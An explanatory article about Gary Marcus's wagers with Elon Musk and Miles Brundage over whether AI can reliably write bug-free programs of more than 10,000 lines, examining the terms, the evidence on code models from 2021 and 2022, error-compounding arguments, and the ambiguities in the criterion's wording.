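# Bets that AI could not write large bug-free programs by 2027 or 2029

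## What did the critics bet, with whom, and on what terms?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of the idea that current AI methods will soon produce machines as generally capable as people. In May 2022 he published an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, in which he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would still be failing at least three of five tasks in 2029. Musk did not accept. In December 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, two months earlier. The bet covers ten tasks and runs to the end of 2027, on terms they published as *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

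Both lists include the same coding criterion, in identical words. It requires an AI system to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count. The criterion is one of five items in the Musk offer and one of ten in the Marcus–Brundage bet, so Marcus could still win both even if an AI system met it.

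### Lines, bugs and tests

Each line of a program usually holds one small instruction, such as adding two numbers or checking whether a customer is over 18. Line count is a crude measure of a program's size, since one programmer may need 200 lines for a job that another does in 50, but it gives a rough idea. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who helped draw up Marcus's list, wrote in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022) that 200 lines is the length of a standard assignment in a second-year computer science class. The coding criterion requires a single program more than fifty times that length.

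A specification is a statement of what a program must do, and a bug is a fault that makes the program do something other than what it should. Suppose a shopkeeper's specification for an ordering program includes the rule that orders over £50 ship free. If the programmer types the sign for "50 or more" instead of the sign for "more than 50", the program has a bug, and an order of exactly £50 will also ship free.

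Programmers look for bugs mostly with tests, which run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. In the shop example, tests with £20 and £60 orders pass. Only a test at exactly £50 exposes the mistake, and somebody has to think of writing it. A program can therefore pass every test written for it and still contain bugs, which makes a "bug-free" criterion hard to verify.

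A library is ready-made code that other programs can call on, for instance to draw a chart or open a spreadsheet. A coding agent is a language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, including code) placed in software that lets it edit files, run programs and tests, read the results and continue. An agent can try again if its program crashes, while a model without such software stops after writing the program. Marcus wrote only "AI", so his sentence covers both agents and models without such software.

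### The offer to Musk

The betting began on Twitter, when Elon Musk told Jack Dorsey, one of the site's founders, that 2029 felt like a pivotal year and added, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." He also hoped for people on Mars, according to the full message in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022).

AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, a term that people in the field use loosely. Marcus, who answered the next day, took it to mean an intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human one. He reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind whom he credits with coining the term in its present use, was happy with that definition. But nobody can settle a bet with a definition of that kind, so Marcus added five predictions. He ordered them from what most people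 find easiest to what takes a high degree of expertise. In 2029, he wrote, AI will not be able to do these things:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Meet the coding criterion.
5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, and turn them into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

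Musk would win if he "or anyone else" beat at least three of the five in 2029. With two or fewer, Marcus would win, because he reasoned that one or two successes would not show that anybody had solved the "general" part of artificial general intelligence. He proposed $100,000 and named no odds, so presumably he meant even money. He also asked Musk to get in touch to agree ground rules, but they never agreed any. The offer has no judges or procedure for testing a program, and it does not define "reliably" or "bug-free".

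Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and academic, matched Marcus's $100,000, and others added money until the pool reached $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported the larger figure in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* on 3 June, three days after the letter. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, an organisation devoted to long-term thinking, offered to host the bet on his website, next to an earlier, related one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, tweeted that the tests would signify real progress. Marcus's last update to the letter that summer, on 7 June, reported that Musk had still not replied.

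So the Musk offer is not, strictly speaking, a bet. Scott Alexander called it purely hypothetical at the time, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022). He also noted that the forecaster Matthew Barnett had put all five predictions on Metaculus, a website where users give probabilities for future events, and that the users thought Musk's side would probably win. Alexander paraphrased the deadline as "before 2029", which shortens it by a year. Marcus wrote "in 2029", which most naturally means by the end of that year.

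Marcus changed the terms once, in June 2024, when he clarified that a single system has to do all three tasks under the three-of-five rule, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". Under the wording that The Next Web reproduced in 2022, he could have lost to three separate programs, such as one that follows films, one that reads novels and one that writes software. In his defence, he had said from the start that generality was the reason for asking for three, and Wadhwa and Marcus wrote in 2022 of AGI itself clearing three benchmarks, which sounds like one system. He also broke no agreement, because nobody had entered into one. Anyone who scores the Musk offer should state which version they are using.

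### Where the list came from, and what else critics staked on code

Marcus explained in the letter that he had adapted the five predictions from something he and Davis had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus. That earlier text seems never to have appeared under their names. Davis's catalogue of his shorter writings, *Surveys and commentary*, lists four pieces from 2022, none of them for Metaculus. The forecasting site has a short notebook by a user called christian, *A public prediction by Gary Marcus* (2022), but it is dated 8 June, a week after the letter, so it is very unlikely to be the original. It is therefore unclear which of the two men settled on 10,000 lines, or whether an earlier draft explained how to check for bugs.

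In February 2022, Davis wrote a comment on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote programs to solve programming-contest problems. AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem and discarded nearly all of them by running them on the problem's sample inputs. It then submitted ten, and a problem counted as solved if one of them was correct. With a million candidates it solved 34% of problems, and its programs were often about 20 lines long. Davis guessed that a 200-line program might need 10<sup>60</sup> candidates, assuming that every additional 20 lines multiplied the number by another million. He added that one couldn't be sure without trying.

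Taken at face value, that guess implied that 10,000 lines was absurdly far off. But Davis set no date and put up no money, so his comment is an argument about one system's method, not a bet. The coding criterion appears to be the only programming challenge published by critics of language models in 2022 that has both a date and a stake.

Marcus made a later offer that is easy to confuse with the first. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, this time with the investor Damion Hankejh, who had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. That letter concerns the end of 2025 and contains no programming task, so its deadline and outcome have no bearing on the coding criterion.

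### The bet with Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus finally got someone, Brundage, to sign a bet with him. Brundage had spent six years at OpenAI, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. He expected rapid progress, though he was not sure he wanted it and thought somebody should put brakes in place. The two agreed that if AI could do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, this would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had arrived.

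Four of the ten tasks come from the Musk offer: the film, the novel, the coding criterion and the mathematical proofs, which the two men later made somewhat easier. They left the cook out. Brundage had paid less attention to robotics, and neither of them wanted the result to hang on unpredictable advances in hardware. The other six tasks are these:

- write short, engaging biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions;
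- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases;
- write books of Pulitzer Prize quality, with little or no human involvement;
- write screenplays of Oscar quality, on the same condition;
- make scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize quality, again on the same condition.

Marcus and Brundage describe four of their tasks as ones ordinary adults might be expected to do, two as work for human experts, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. If their list is in that order, the coding task is one of the two for experts, along with the legal briefs. That would put writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines within the ordinary reach of a professional, which many professionals would dispute.

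Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight or more tasks, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can do seven or fewer. Someone who risks $20,000 to gain $2,000 must win ten times out of eleven to break even, so on paper Brundage was claiming to be about 91% sure. According to an update to the post, the odds reflect his strong confidence, and readers should infer nothing from them about Marcus's beliefs. Both men have also promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so $22,000 goes to charity either way, and the winner picks the charities.

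The bet between Marcus and Brundage settles much of what the Musk offer left open. A panel of judges, whom both men must agree on, will decide the outcome. The judges have broad discretion and may consult anyone they like. They may also take months to decide, so a verdict may well not come until partway through 2028.

The judges are also supposed to ask whether a task was technically feasible by the end of 2027 at modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks for each task. A task does not fail just because no system has tried it, for example because there was no money in it. This could help Brundage on the coding criterion. Companies have good reason to let AI write long programs, but few have a reason to do it without relying on libraries and then fix every bug to satisfy a bet. If nobody has done this by the deadline, the judges can still decide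 that a small team with that budget could have.

The generality rule is looser than the one in the current Musk offer. Ten completely separate systems don't qualify, nor does a system built entirely for one task, but some tailoring is allowed. Marcus and Brundage point out that nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. A general model with some extra training or software for programming would probably qualify, though the judges again decide how much is too much.

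Marcus and Brundage trace their tasks to two essays and proposed bets of Marcus's from 2023 and 2024. This seems right for most of the new tasks. Marcus's *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* lists the biographies, the legal briefs and all three prize-winning feats in nearly the same words. But the coding sentence dates from May 2022. The bet drops the original's opening words, "In 2029, AI will not be able to", and repeats the rest word for word, including the bracket about libraries. Perhaps Marcus had repeated his old list in one of the later essays; he and Brundage do not explain. The judges will have to assess the AI of 2027 using a sentence that Marcus wrote half a year before ChatGPT came out.

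### How Marcus could be wrong about code and win anyway

In one hypothetical case, an AI system presented in autumn 2027 indisputably meets the coding criterion. Shopkeepers and dentists describe what they want, and the system returns 15,000-line programs in which nobody finds a bug, however long they look. It also converts mathematical proofs, writes sound legal briefs and accurate obituaries, and learns new video games in an afternoon. But it still muddles the motives of characters in new films and novels, can't cook, and produces no writing or discoveries of prize standard. Its abilities and limits stay the same through 2029.

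| Task | In the Musk offer? | In the Marcus–Brundage bet? | Imagined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Cook in any kitchen | Yes | No | Fails |
| **Coding criterion** | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Convert mathematical proofs | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Biographies and obituaries | No | Yes | Succeeds |
| New video games | No | Yes | Succeeds |
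| Legal briefs | No | Yes | Succeeds |
| Pulitzer-quality books | No | Yes | Fails |
| Oscar-quality screenplays | No | Yes | Fails |
| Nobel-quality discoveries | No | Yes | Fails |
| **Successes** | **2 of 5 (3 needed)** | **5 of 10 (8 needed)** | |

Marcus comfortably wins his bet with Brundage and would have won the one with Musk, but his prediction about code was wrong.

If the system could also understand films and novels, it would have done four of the five tasks in the Musk offer, and Marcus would lose. He would still beat Brundage by one task, because the system would have done seven of the tasks on that list, all except the three prize-winning feats. Brundage can't win unless AI achieves at least one of those three. A reader commented under the post that few people can do any of them, so they demand much more than he would expect of AGI. He told Marcus that he had probably got a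 good deal.

Marcus would lose under the Musk offer if one system could follow films, read novels and convert proofs, even if it could not write software. Brundage could also win without the coding criterion, but he would then need AI to complete eight of the remaining nine tasks, including at least two of the three prize-winning feats (Nobel, Oscar and Pulitzer). Meeting the coding criterion would reduce that minimum to one.

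Metaculus forecasters have judged the two wagers very differently. The 54 people who answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below the 91% his odds implied. Forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would complete more than two of Marcus's five tasks from 2022 before 2030.

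## Why did 10,000 correct lines look out of reach in 2022?

When Marcus wrote to Musk in May 2022, the best code models produced programs of a few dozen lines at most and failed in the large majority of their attempts at hard problems. To meet the coding criterion, they would have to write programs hundreds of times longer with almost perfect accuracy. Marcus also doubted the whole approach. His doubts were about AGI in general, and he never explained how they applied to the coding task, but the connection is easy to infer.

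### Marcus's reasons

Marcus's main worry was rare cases. Deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, learns patterns from huge numbers of examples. Marcus argued that it does well in everyday situations, where examples are plentiful, and struggles in unusual ones, where they are scarce. People can often reason through situations they have never met. As an example of deep learning's failures, he cited a Tesla that had recently driven itself into a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport, presumably because its training data included few jets.

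Software has to handle many rare cases. Public code contains thousands of online shops, so a model has plenty of examples of adding up an order, but few or none of refunding an order that the customer paid for partly with a gift voucher, when the tax rate has since changed. A translator can still do a decent job despite handling the odd rare phrase badly, but a program that gets the refund wrong has a bug, and the coding criterion, taken literally, allows none.

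Some evidence at the time supported this worry. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested how well two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, estimated the probability of sentences. It reports that the errors grew with sentence length, and faster than the accumulation of small errors could explain. Longer sentences are also usually rarer. The models were small and the sentences were ordinary ones, so the result is only weak direct evidence about code.

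Marcus also thought that nobody had an adequate method for building complex cognitive systems. He compared the work to whack-a-mole, because solving one problem often creates another. When an ordinary program miscalculates a price, a programmer can step through it to find the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line to find. Its developers can collect more data, add more layers and retrain, then check what else has changed. On this view, a company might fix its code model's mistakes with dates and find that it now makes mistakes with currencies.

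Marcus's remaining reason was that deep learning did not yet have the tools for writing verifiable code. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program satisfies a precise specification, and it can rule out whole classes of bugs that tests might miss. Marcus thought such methods might eventually help, but somebody would probably have to develop the missing tools soon for Musk to win.

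The arguments about debugging and proof seem weaker for code than for driverless cars. They mostly concern the inside of the AI system, which nobody can read, but the system's output is ordinary code that a programmer can read, run and step through. A car has to recognise the jet before hitting it, while a code model can make repeated mistakes as long as somebody catches them before the customer gets the program. The argument from rare cases holds up better, because somebody has to think of a rare case before they can check it.

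### Code models in 2021 and 2022

The standard reference point was Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues, including Brundage, tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they had written by hand. Each problem describes a single function, a small self-contained piece of a program, and has about eight tests on average.

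Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3, the general language model it was based on, solved none. Codex had a 90% chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, a 17% chance of adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and a 0.5% chance of undoing a simple scrambling of letters. Chen and colleagues thought that a strong student who had just finished an introductory course would solve more of the problems than Codex did.

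With 100 attempts per problem, the score rose to 70.2%, but that counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passes the tests. Someone without tests has to choose one program without knowing whether it works. In 2021, Chen and colleagues measured how much the tests helped an improved version of Codex. It solved 77.5% of problems when they used the tests to choose a program, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

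The best support for the critics comes from a separate experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked Codex to write functions that chained together several simple text operations. They drew these from a set of 13 that they had written, each taking one line of code, such as "convert the string to lowercase" or "remove every third character from the string". Each extra step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. If that continued, ten extra steps would divide the pass rate by at least a thousand. Chen and colleagues pointed out that human programmers don't behave like this, since anyone who can chain two such steps should be able to chain any number.

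Codex also missed details in its instructions. In one example with four numbers, it had to add 3 to *y*, subtract 4 from both *x* and *w*, and return the product of all four. It did not subtract 4 from *w*, and then it returned the wrong product. A 10,000-line program contains thousands of small requirements like these, many of them hundreds of lines apart.

AlphaCode, the DeepMind system that Davis commented on, was the state of the art when Marcus wrote. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports its results in ten simulated programming contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it finished slightly below the middle of the field. Contest problems take some ingenuity, and no computer system had done that well before. But fewer than 1% of the programs it generated passed even the example tests printed in the problem statement.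 Its output was also limited to 768 tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. At perhaps ten tokens a line, that is about 75 lines of code.

*JavaBench* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the average solution length for 24 sets of programming problems. Solutions average 11.5 lines in HumanEval and 59.8 in CodeContests, the set that DeepMind built for AlphaCode. The 10,000 lines required by the coding criterion are about 870 times the HumanEval average and 170 times the CodeContests average. Cao and colleagues also tested five models, including GPT-3.5, on four student projects averaging 1,740 lines. The models only had to fill in a ready-made skeleton, but none completed a project correctly. Undergraduates had averaged 91% on the same projects.

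### How small errors add up

The best-known general argument against long correct outputs comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Language models of the usual kind write one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, gives the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as

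P(correct) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Better training can reduce *e*, but LeCun considered the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024), several researchers had made the argument informally by 2023, and Dziri and colleagues gave a more formal proof that year. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the best-known version to a 2022 position paper by LeCun.

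Miranda calculates that a model that gets 1% of tokens wrong has an even chance of writing about 70 tokens without a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1%, the length rises to about 700 tokens. At ten tokens a line, those lengths are 7 and 70 lines of code, roughly the range in which Codex and AlphaCode worked. For an even chance of writing 10,000 correct lines, a model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 144,000 tokens.

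In practice it may be worse, because one mistake can lead to others. Once a model has written something false, it continues as if it were true, which researchers call exposure bias. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commenter's example from chess, in which a model analysing a game writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't, and from then on analyses the wrong position. Chen and colleagues found something similar in code. When they put subtle bugs into the code that Codex had to continue, it wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when told to write correct code. The gap was larger for larger models.

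The same reasoning works with bugs instead of tokens, which is more convenient here because programmers count bugs per thousand lines. They call this the defect density. Suppose that bugs fall independently at an average density of *d* per thousand lines. A program of *L* thousand lines then has *dL* bugs on average, and the chance that it has none is

P(no bugs) = exp(−*dL*)

where exp(−*x*) means *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, with *e* now standing for the mathematical constant 2.718… and no longer for an error rate.

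| Bugs per thousand lines | Chance of no bugs in 20 lines | In 1,000 lines | In 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 99% | 90% |

A programmer who averages one bug per thousand lines will rarely leave a bug in programs as short as AlphaCode's, but would write a bug-free 10,000-line program only about once in 22,000 attempts. Raising the chance to 90% would require averaging about one bug per 100,000 lines.

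The formula assumes that bugs are independent, but real bugs probably cluster. For example, a model might leave two bugs per thousand lines in half of its programs, because it misunderstood the specification, and none in the other half. Its average would be one bug per thousand lines, for which the table gives a 0.005% chance that a 10,000-line program has no bugs. The actual chance would be about 50%. The model still wouldn't be reliable, because the other half of its 10,000-line programs would have about 20 bugs each.

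LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. He called them "doomed" again at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In April 2026 he told an audience that they are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But his 2024 slides list help with writing code among the things these models are good for. This is consistent with his criticism because a programmer who uses such help can check it and correct the mistakes, and the formula does not account for corrections.

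### What testing and repair change

Some critics of the argument dispute the exponent, *n*. In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on anything far back in the text. The other tokens get easier to predict as the text grows longer. If only mistakes on the 5% to 10% matter, the number of chances to go wrong is much smaller than *n*, and for some tasks it stops growing.

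This helps less with large programs than one might hope. A 10,000-line program has about 100,000 tokens, and 5% to 10% of those is still 5,000 to 10,000. If the error rate on those tokens alone is 0.1%, the chance of a perfect program is between 0.005% and 0.7%. There is also little reason to think that the number of important decisions levels off as a program grows, because every new feature has to fit in with the old ones. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) also rejects the idea that length itself causes failure, but it still predicts that failure rises steeply where the number of facts and connections grows with the problem.

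The better reply is that mistakes need not be permanent. In a 2024 conversation recounted in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that independent errors were a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself. A commenter under the LessWrong post argued that a model that reasons in writing can produce a wrong answer, detect the mistake and revise it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. Miranda writes that the algebra is fine, but that it assumes errors are equally likely at every position, independent of one another and impossible to undo.

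Suppose instead that a model goes off track on 1% of steps and, whenever it is off track, has a 20% chance per step of getting back. The share of time it is on track then levels off at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long it continues. That would be enough for a conversation, but a wrong line in a program stays wrong, even if everything after it is right, until somebody goes back and fixes it, which a coding agent can do. Miranda suggests that the useful comparison is between models with and without a reliable checker, but he proposes this as an experiment and reports no results.

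Davis guessed that a system would need 10<sup>60</sup> candidates to produce a correct 200-line program. That is right if the system generates whole programs and throws away the failures, because all ten blocks of 20 lines have to be correct in the same candidate. If each block has its own tests, the system can keep a correct block and move on to the next. At Davis's rate of a million candidates per block, it then needs only ten million in all. This works only if every block has tests and the finished blocks work together.

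Repair has a limit too, which a made-up example shows. An agent writes a 10,000-line program with 100 bugs. Its tests can expose 95 of them, and the other 5 lie in situations that no test covers. In each round the agent runs the tests and repairs half of the bugs that they can expose, but for every ten repairs it introduces one new bug. The net reduction is therefore 45% per round. (The example assumes that the tests can expose the new bugs as well.)

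| Rounds of repair | Bugs that the tests can expose | Bugs that no test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 1 | 52 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 5 |

After ten rounds, an average of about 0.2 bugs that the tests can expose remain, so most such programs pass every test. The collapse that LeCun's formula predicts does not happen, even though the agent is not an especially careful programmer. But all 5 of the bugs that the tests cannot expose remain, and they would remain even after a thousand rounds.

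A better programmer would leave fewer bugs, and better tests would expose more of them. To have a 90% chance of a bug-free program, the agent must leave only about 0.1 bugs on average. If it starts with 100, its tests must expose 99.9% of them. Even if it starts with only 10, it must know what to test well enough to expose 99% of them.

Even the tiny programs of 2022 were hard to check for correctness. Li and colleagues picked 50 HumanEval problems that one of their models had apparently solved, and read one of its programs for each. All the programs had passed every test, but 30% were wrong. In an early version of CodeContests, the figure was 62%. Li and colleagues cut it to 4% by raising the average number of tests per problem from about 12 to about 200 and removing problems with poor tests. Other researchers later gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests and found a significant amount of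 previously undetected faulty code, according to *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2024).

Li and colleagues, though, already had correct programs to supply the right answers for their extra tests. They made the inputs by altering existing ones, ran 30 correct programs on each, and kept a test only if all 30 gave the same answer. When a shopkeeper describes a new program, no correct version exists yet, so the agent has to work out from the description, or by asking the shopkeeper, which unusual situations could arise and what should happen in each. Marcus's argument from rare cases therefore applies to writing the tests as much as to writing the program.

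## What does each phrase of the coding criterion require?

Nearly every phrase of Marcus's coding criterion has an easy reading and a hard one, so an agent whose program still has five bugs could either fail or pass comfortably. Programmers noticed this within weeks, when Scott Alexander wrote about the Musk offer on Astral Codex Ten and readers questioned the task in the comments. Some of them may have seen only his summary, which shortened the task to writing bug-free code of 10,000 or more lines from natural language specifications. It left out "reliably", the non-expert user and the bracket about libraries. Marcus's full sentence answers one or two of their questions, but not the main ones.

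### "Reliably"

A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post complained that the bet is unclear about repeatability, which leaves it open to cherry-picking. A company could have an agent write 500 programs and show the judges only the best one. The word "reliably" presumably rules that out, but to apply it the judges need a success rate and a set of programs.

For one of the other tasks, converting mathematical proofs, Marcus and Brundage responded to a mathematician's concerns by proposing to test the system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with only 20 out of 20 counting as success. They have published nothing similar for code. If the judges applied the same rule to code, a system that gets 90% of programs right would pass about 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>), and one that gets 99% right would pass about 82% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, a system would need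 to get nearly 97% of programs right.

Manifold is a website where people trade on forecasts, mostly with play money, and any user can write a question. The creator of one question, *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line codebase before 2026?*, independently arrived at a similar figure, asking for 95% average reliability. (To refactor a program is to reorganise its code without changing what it does.) One trader thought 95% was highly unrealistic, since he used GPT-4 daily and found it maybe 80% accurate on an average task. Another asked whether one example would be enough or whether the creator would pick programs at random.

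That last question matters at least as much as the percentage. Another reader of Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out that an operating system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, the website that hosts Marcus's newsletter. A system might get 99% of online shops right and 10% of compilers. Whether it is reliable then depends on how many compilers are in the sample, which Marcus's sentence doesn't specify.

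### "More than 10,000 lines", without gluing

Length is easy to inflate. A programmer can spread one instruction over five lines, paste the same block in twelve places, or type in a table of 9,000 towns and their postcodes, one to a line. All of this is code, and the table is very easy to get right. The length requirement can also exclude better work, because a system's 4,000-line program is too short to count even if a human team would have needed 12,000 lines to solve the same problem.

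Programming languages also differ in how much they can express per line. The reader who mentioned compilers estimated that 10,000 lines of Prolog, a compact language based on logic, can express hundreds of times as much as 10,000 lines of Cobol, a wordy one that many banks still use. "Hundreds" sounds too high, but even with a factor of five, a program that takes 10,000 lines in one language would take only 2,000 in another and fall far short of the criterion. It is probably best to treat 10,000 lines as a rough description of a project's size and to ignore padding.

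The bracket about libraries is meant to rule out another way of inflating a program's size. Somebody could write 200 lines that start up a ready-made shop system of 50,000 lines, and claim to have built a large program. Marcus clearly didn't want to count that, but he can hardly have meant to ban libraries, because almost all software uses them. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) recalled that a library of reusable routines was central to the design of EDSAC, a computer built in Cambridge in the 1940s, and he counted such routines among the greatest inventions in software.

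The best-known attempt to make the criterion usable is Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. Its creator dropped the bracket because he could not tell what Marcus meant by it, and asked whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, a low-level language in which programmers spell out each step for the processor. He accepts any program that uses libraries no more than human programmers normally do. This seems fair, provided the library's own lines don't count towards the 10,000. A program could then call a library to draw charts or take card payments, but it would still need 10,000 lines of its own.

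The same creator was unsure whether "in 2029" means the start or the end of the year and chose the end, which is the more natural reading. The choice matters only if AI first meets the criterion during 2029, and the question doesn't arise in the Marcus–Brundage bet.

### The specification and the user

A commenter at Astral Codex Ten asked how exhaustive the specification would be, since it could be anything from a one-line request to five hundred separate requirements. He also asked whether the AI could ask the user questions, and suspected that the way it handled them would be the better test of intelligence. It surely can, because the criterion's full sentence allows either a written specification "or" interactions with a non-expert user.

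The criterion does not set a length for the specification, and a longer one could make the task easier in some ways and harder in others. Five hundred numbered requirements would define what the system should do in hundreds of situations, but the judges could also check the program against each one. If the specification were only "I want to sell candles online", the system would have to guess almost everything, but hardly anything it built would contradict the request.

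The length of a specification for a given amount of code varies widely. In Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model* (2024), a question about whether AI could write a complex program of 2,000 lines, the creator planned to give the AI a 3,000-word description. Manifold users could submit their own attempts, as long as the prompt looked like an English description with some technical detail. At that ratio, a 10,000-line program would have a specification of 15,000 words, or about 30 pages. Charles Fishman reported in *They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 Fast Company article, that the specifications for the Space Shuttle's flight software ran to 40,000 pages for 420,000 lines of code, or nearly 1,000 pages per 10,000 lines.

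The words "non-expert user" limit how much help the system may have. If a shopkeeper tries the program and complains that the total is wrong whenever she uses a voucher, she has found a bug without needing to know programming, so the criterion seems to allow her help. But a programmer who opens the code and tells the agent that it rounds the price before adding the tax has done part of the expert's job, which should disqualify the result on the conversational route.

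The rule on expert help is less clear when the AI works from a written specification, because Marcus did not say who writes it. A programmer could write an extremely careful one in advance and then give no further help. It seems reasonable to allow expert help before the work starts and forbid it afterwards, but that is a guess at what Marcus wanted.

There is also no limit on the number of rounds of interaction. If the shopkeeper reports 40 bugs over six months and the agent fixes every one, the program may well end up bug-free only through interactions with a non-expert user, but few people would call that reliable construction. The judges would have to decide when the system has delivered the program, and count the bugs from that moment.

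### "Bug-free"

A bug is a departure from what the program should do, so without a specification there are no bugs, and a vague specification leaves some behaviour neither right nor wrong. For example, a shop might have a rule that orders over £50 ship free. If a customer orders £55 of candles and pays £10 of it with a voucher, it is unclear under this rule whether the order counts as £55 or £45, so the program would be correct whether or not it charged for delivery. The shopkeeper may still call the result a bug, and her business partner may disagree.

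Settling every such case would take many more rules. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten thought that a "crazy sharp" account of what bug-free means for a program would probably itself take 10,000 lines, and he had a point, because a description that settles everything a program does is almost the program itself. The description can also contain mistakes. Even a machine-checked proof, like the one for the operating system kernel seL4, shows only that the code matches its written specification.

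The same commenter observed that many bugs arise because the world, rather than the code, differs from what the programmer expected. For example, a government changes a tax rate mid-month, or a customer has a one-letter surname. If nobody mentioned such customers, it's hard to say whether a program that rejects them has a bug or the specification has a gap.

Even if the specification is perfectly clear, the judges still need to know whether the program ever departs from it. The computer scientist Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers (up to about eight digits each). There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The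 circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its whole life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so it had to get every one right.

"Never" is a slight exaggeration. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains, somebody who tests every possible input of a function has shown that it has no bugs, and Dijkstra knew this. Faster machines have also made his example feasible: a processor that does a billion multiplications a second would get through all 2<sup>54</sup> in about seven months. But this doesn't help much with larger programs. In a shop with 1,000 products, a customer can add ten items to the basket in 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years, and that leaves out other actions, such as using a voucher.

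Some faults escape testing because it is hard to write a test for them. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives documentation quality as an example. If the specification asks for clear instructions and the program comes with muddled ones, an automatic test is unlikely to detect the problem.

Perhaps a cleverer tool could read the code and work out whether it has bugs without running every case. For a particular program this is often possible. But no tool can do it for all programs, as the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. In plain words, Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that takes an arbitrary program and always answers correctly whether it behaves in some specified way. (The exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.)

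No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a bug. If a shop's program runs another program, X, in the background and wrongly charges every customer double once X finishes, then the shop's program has this bug exactly when X eventually finishes. A procedure that could always detect the bug could therefore determine, for every program X, whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

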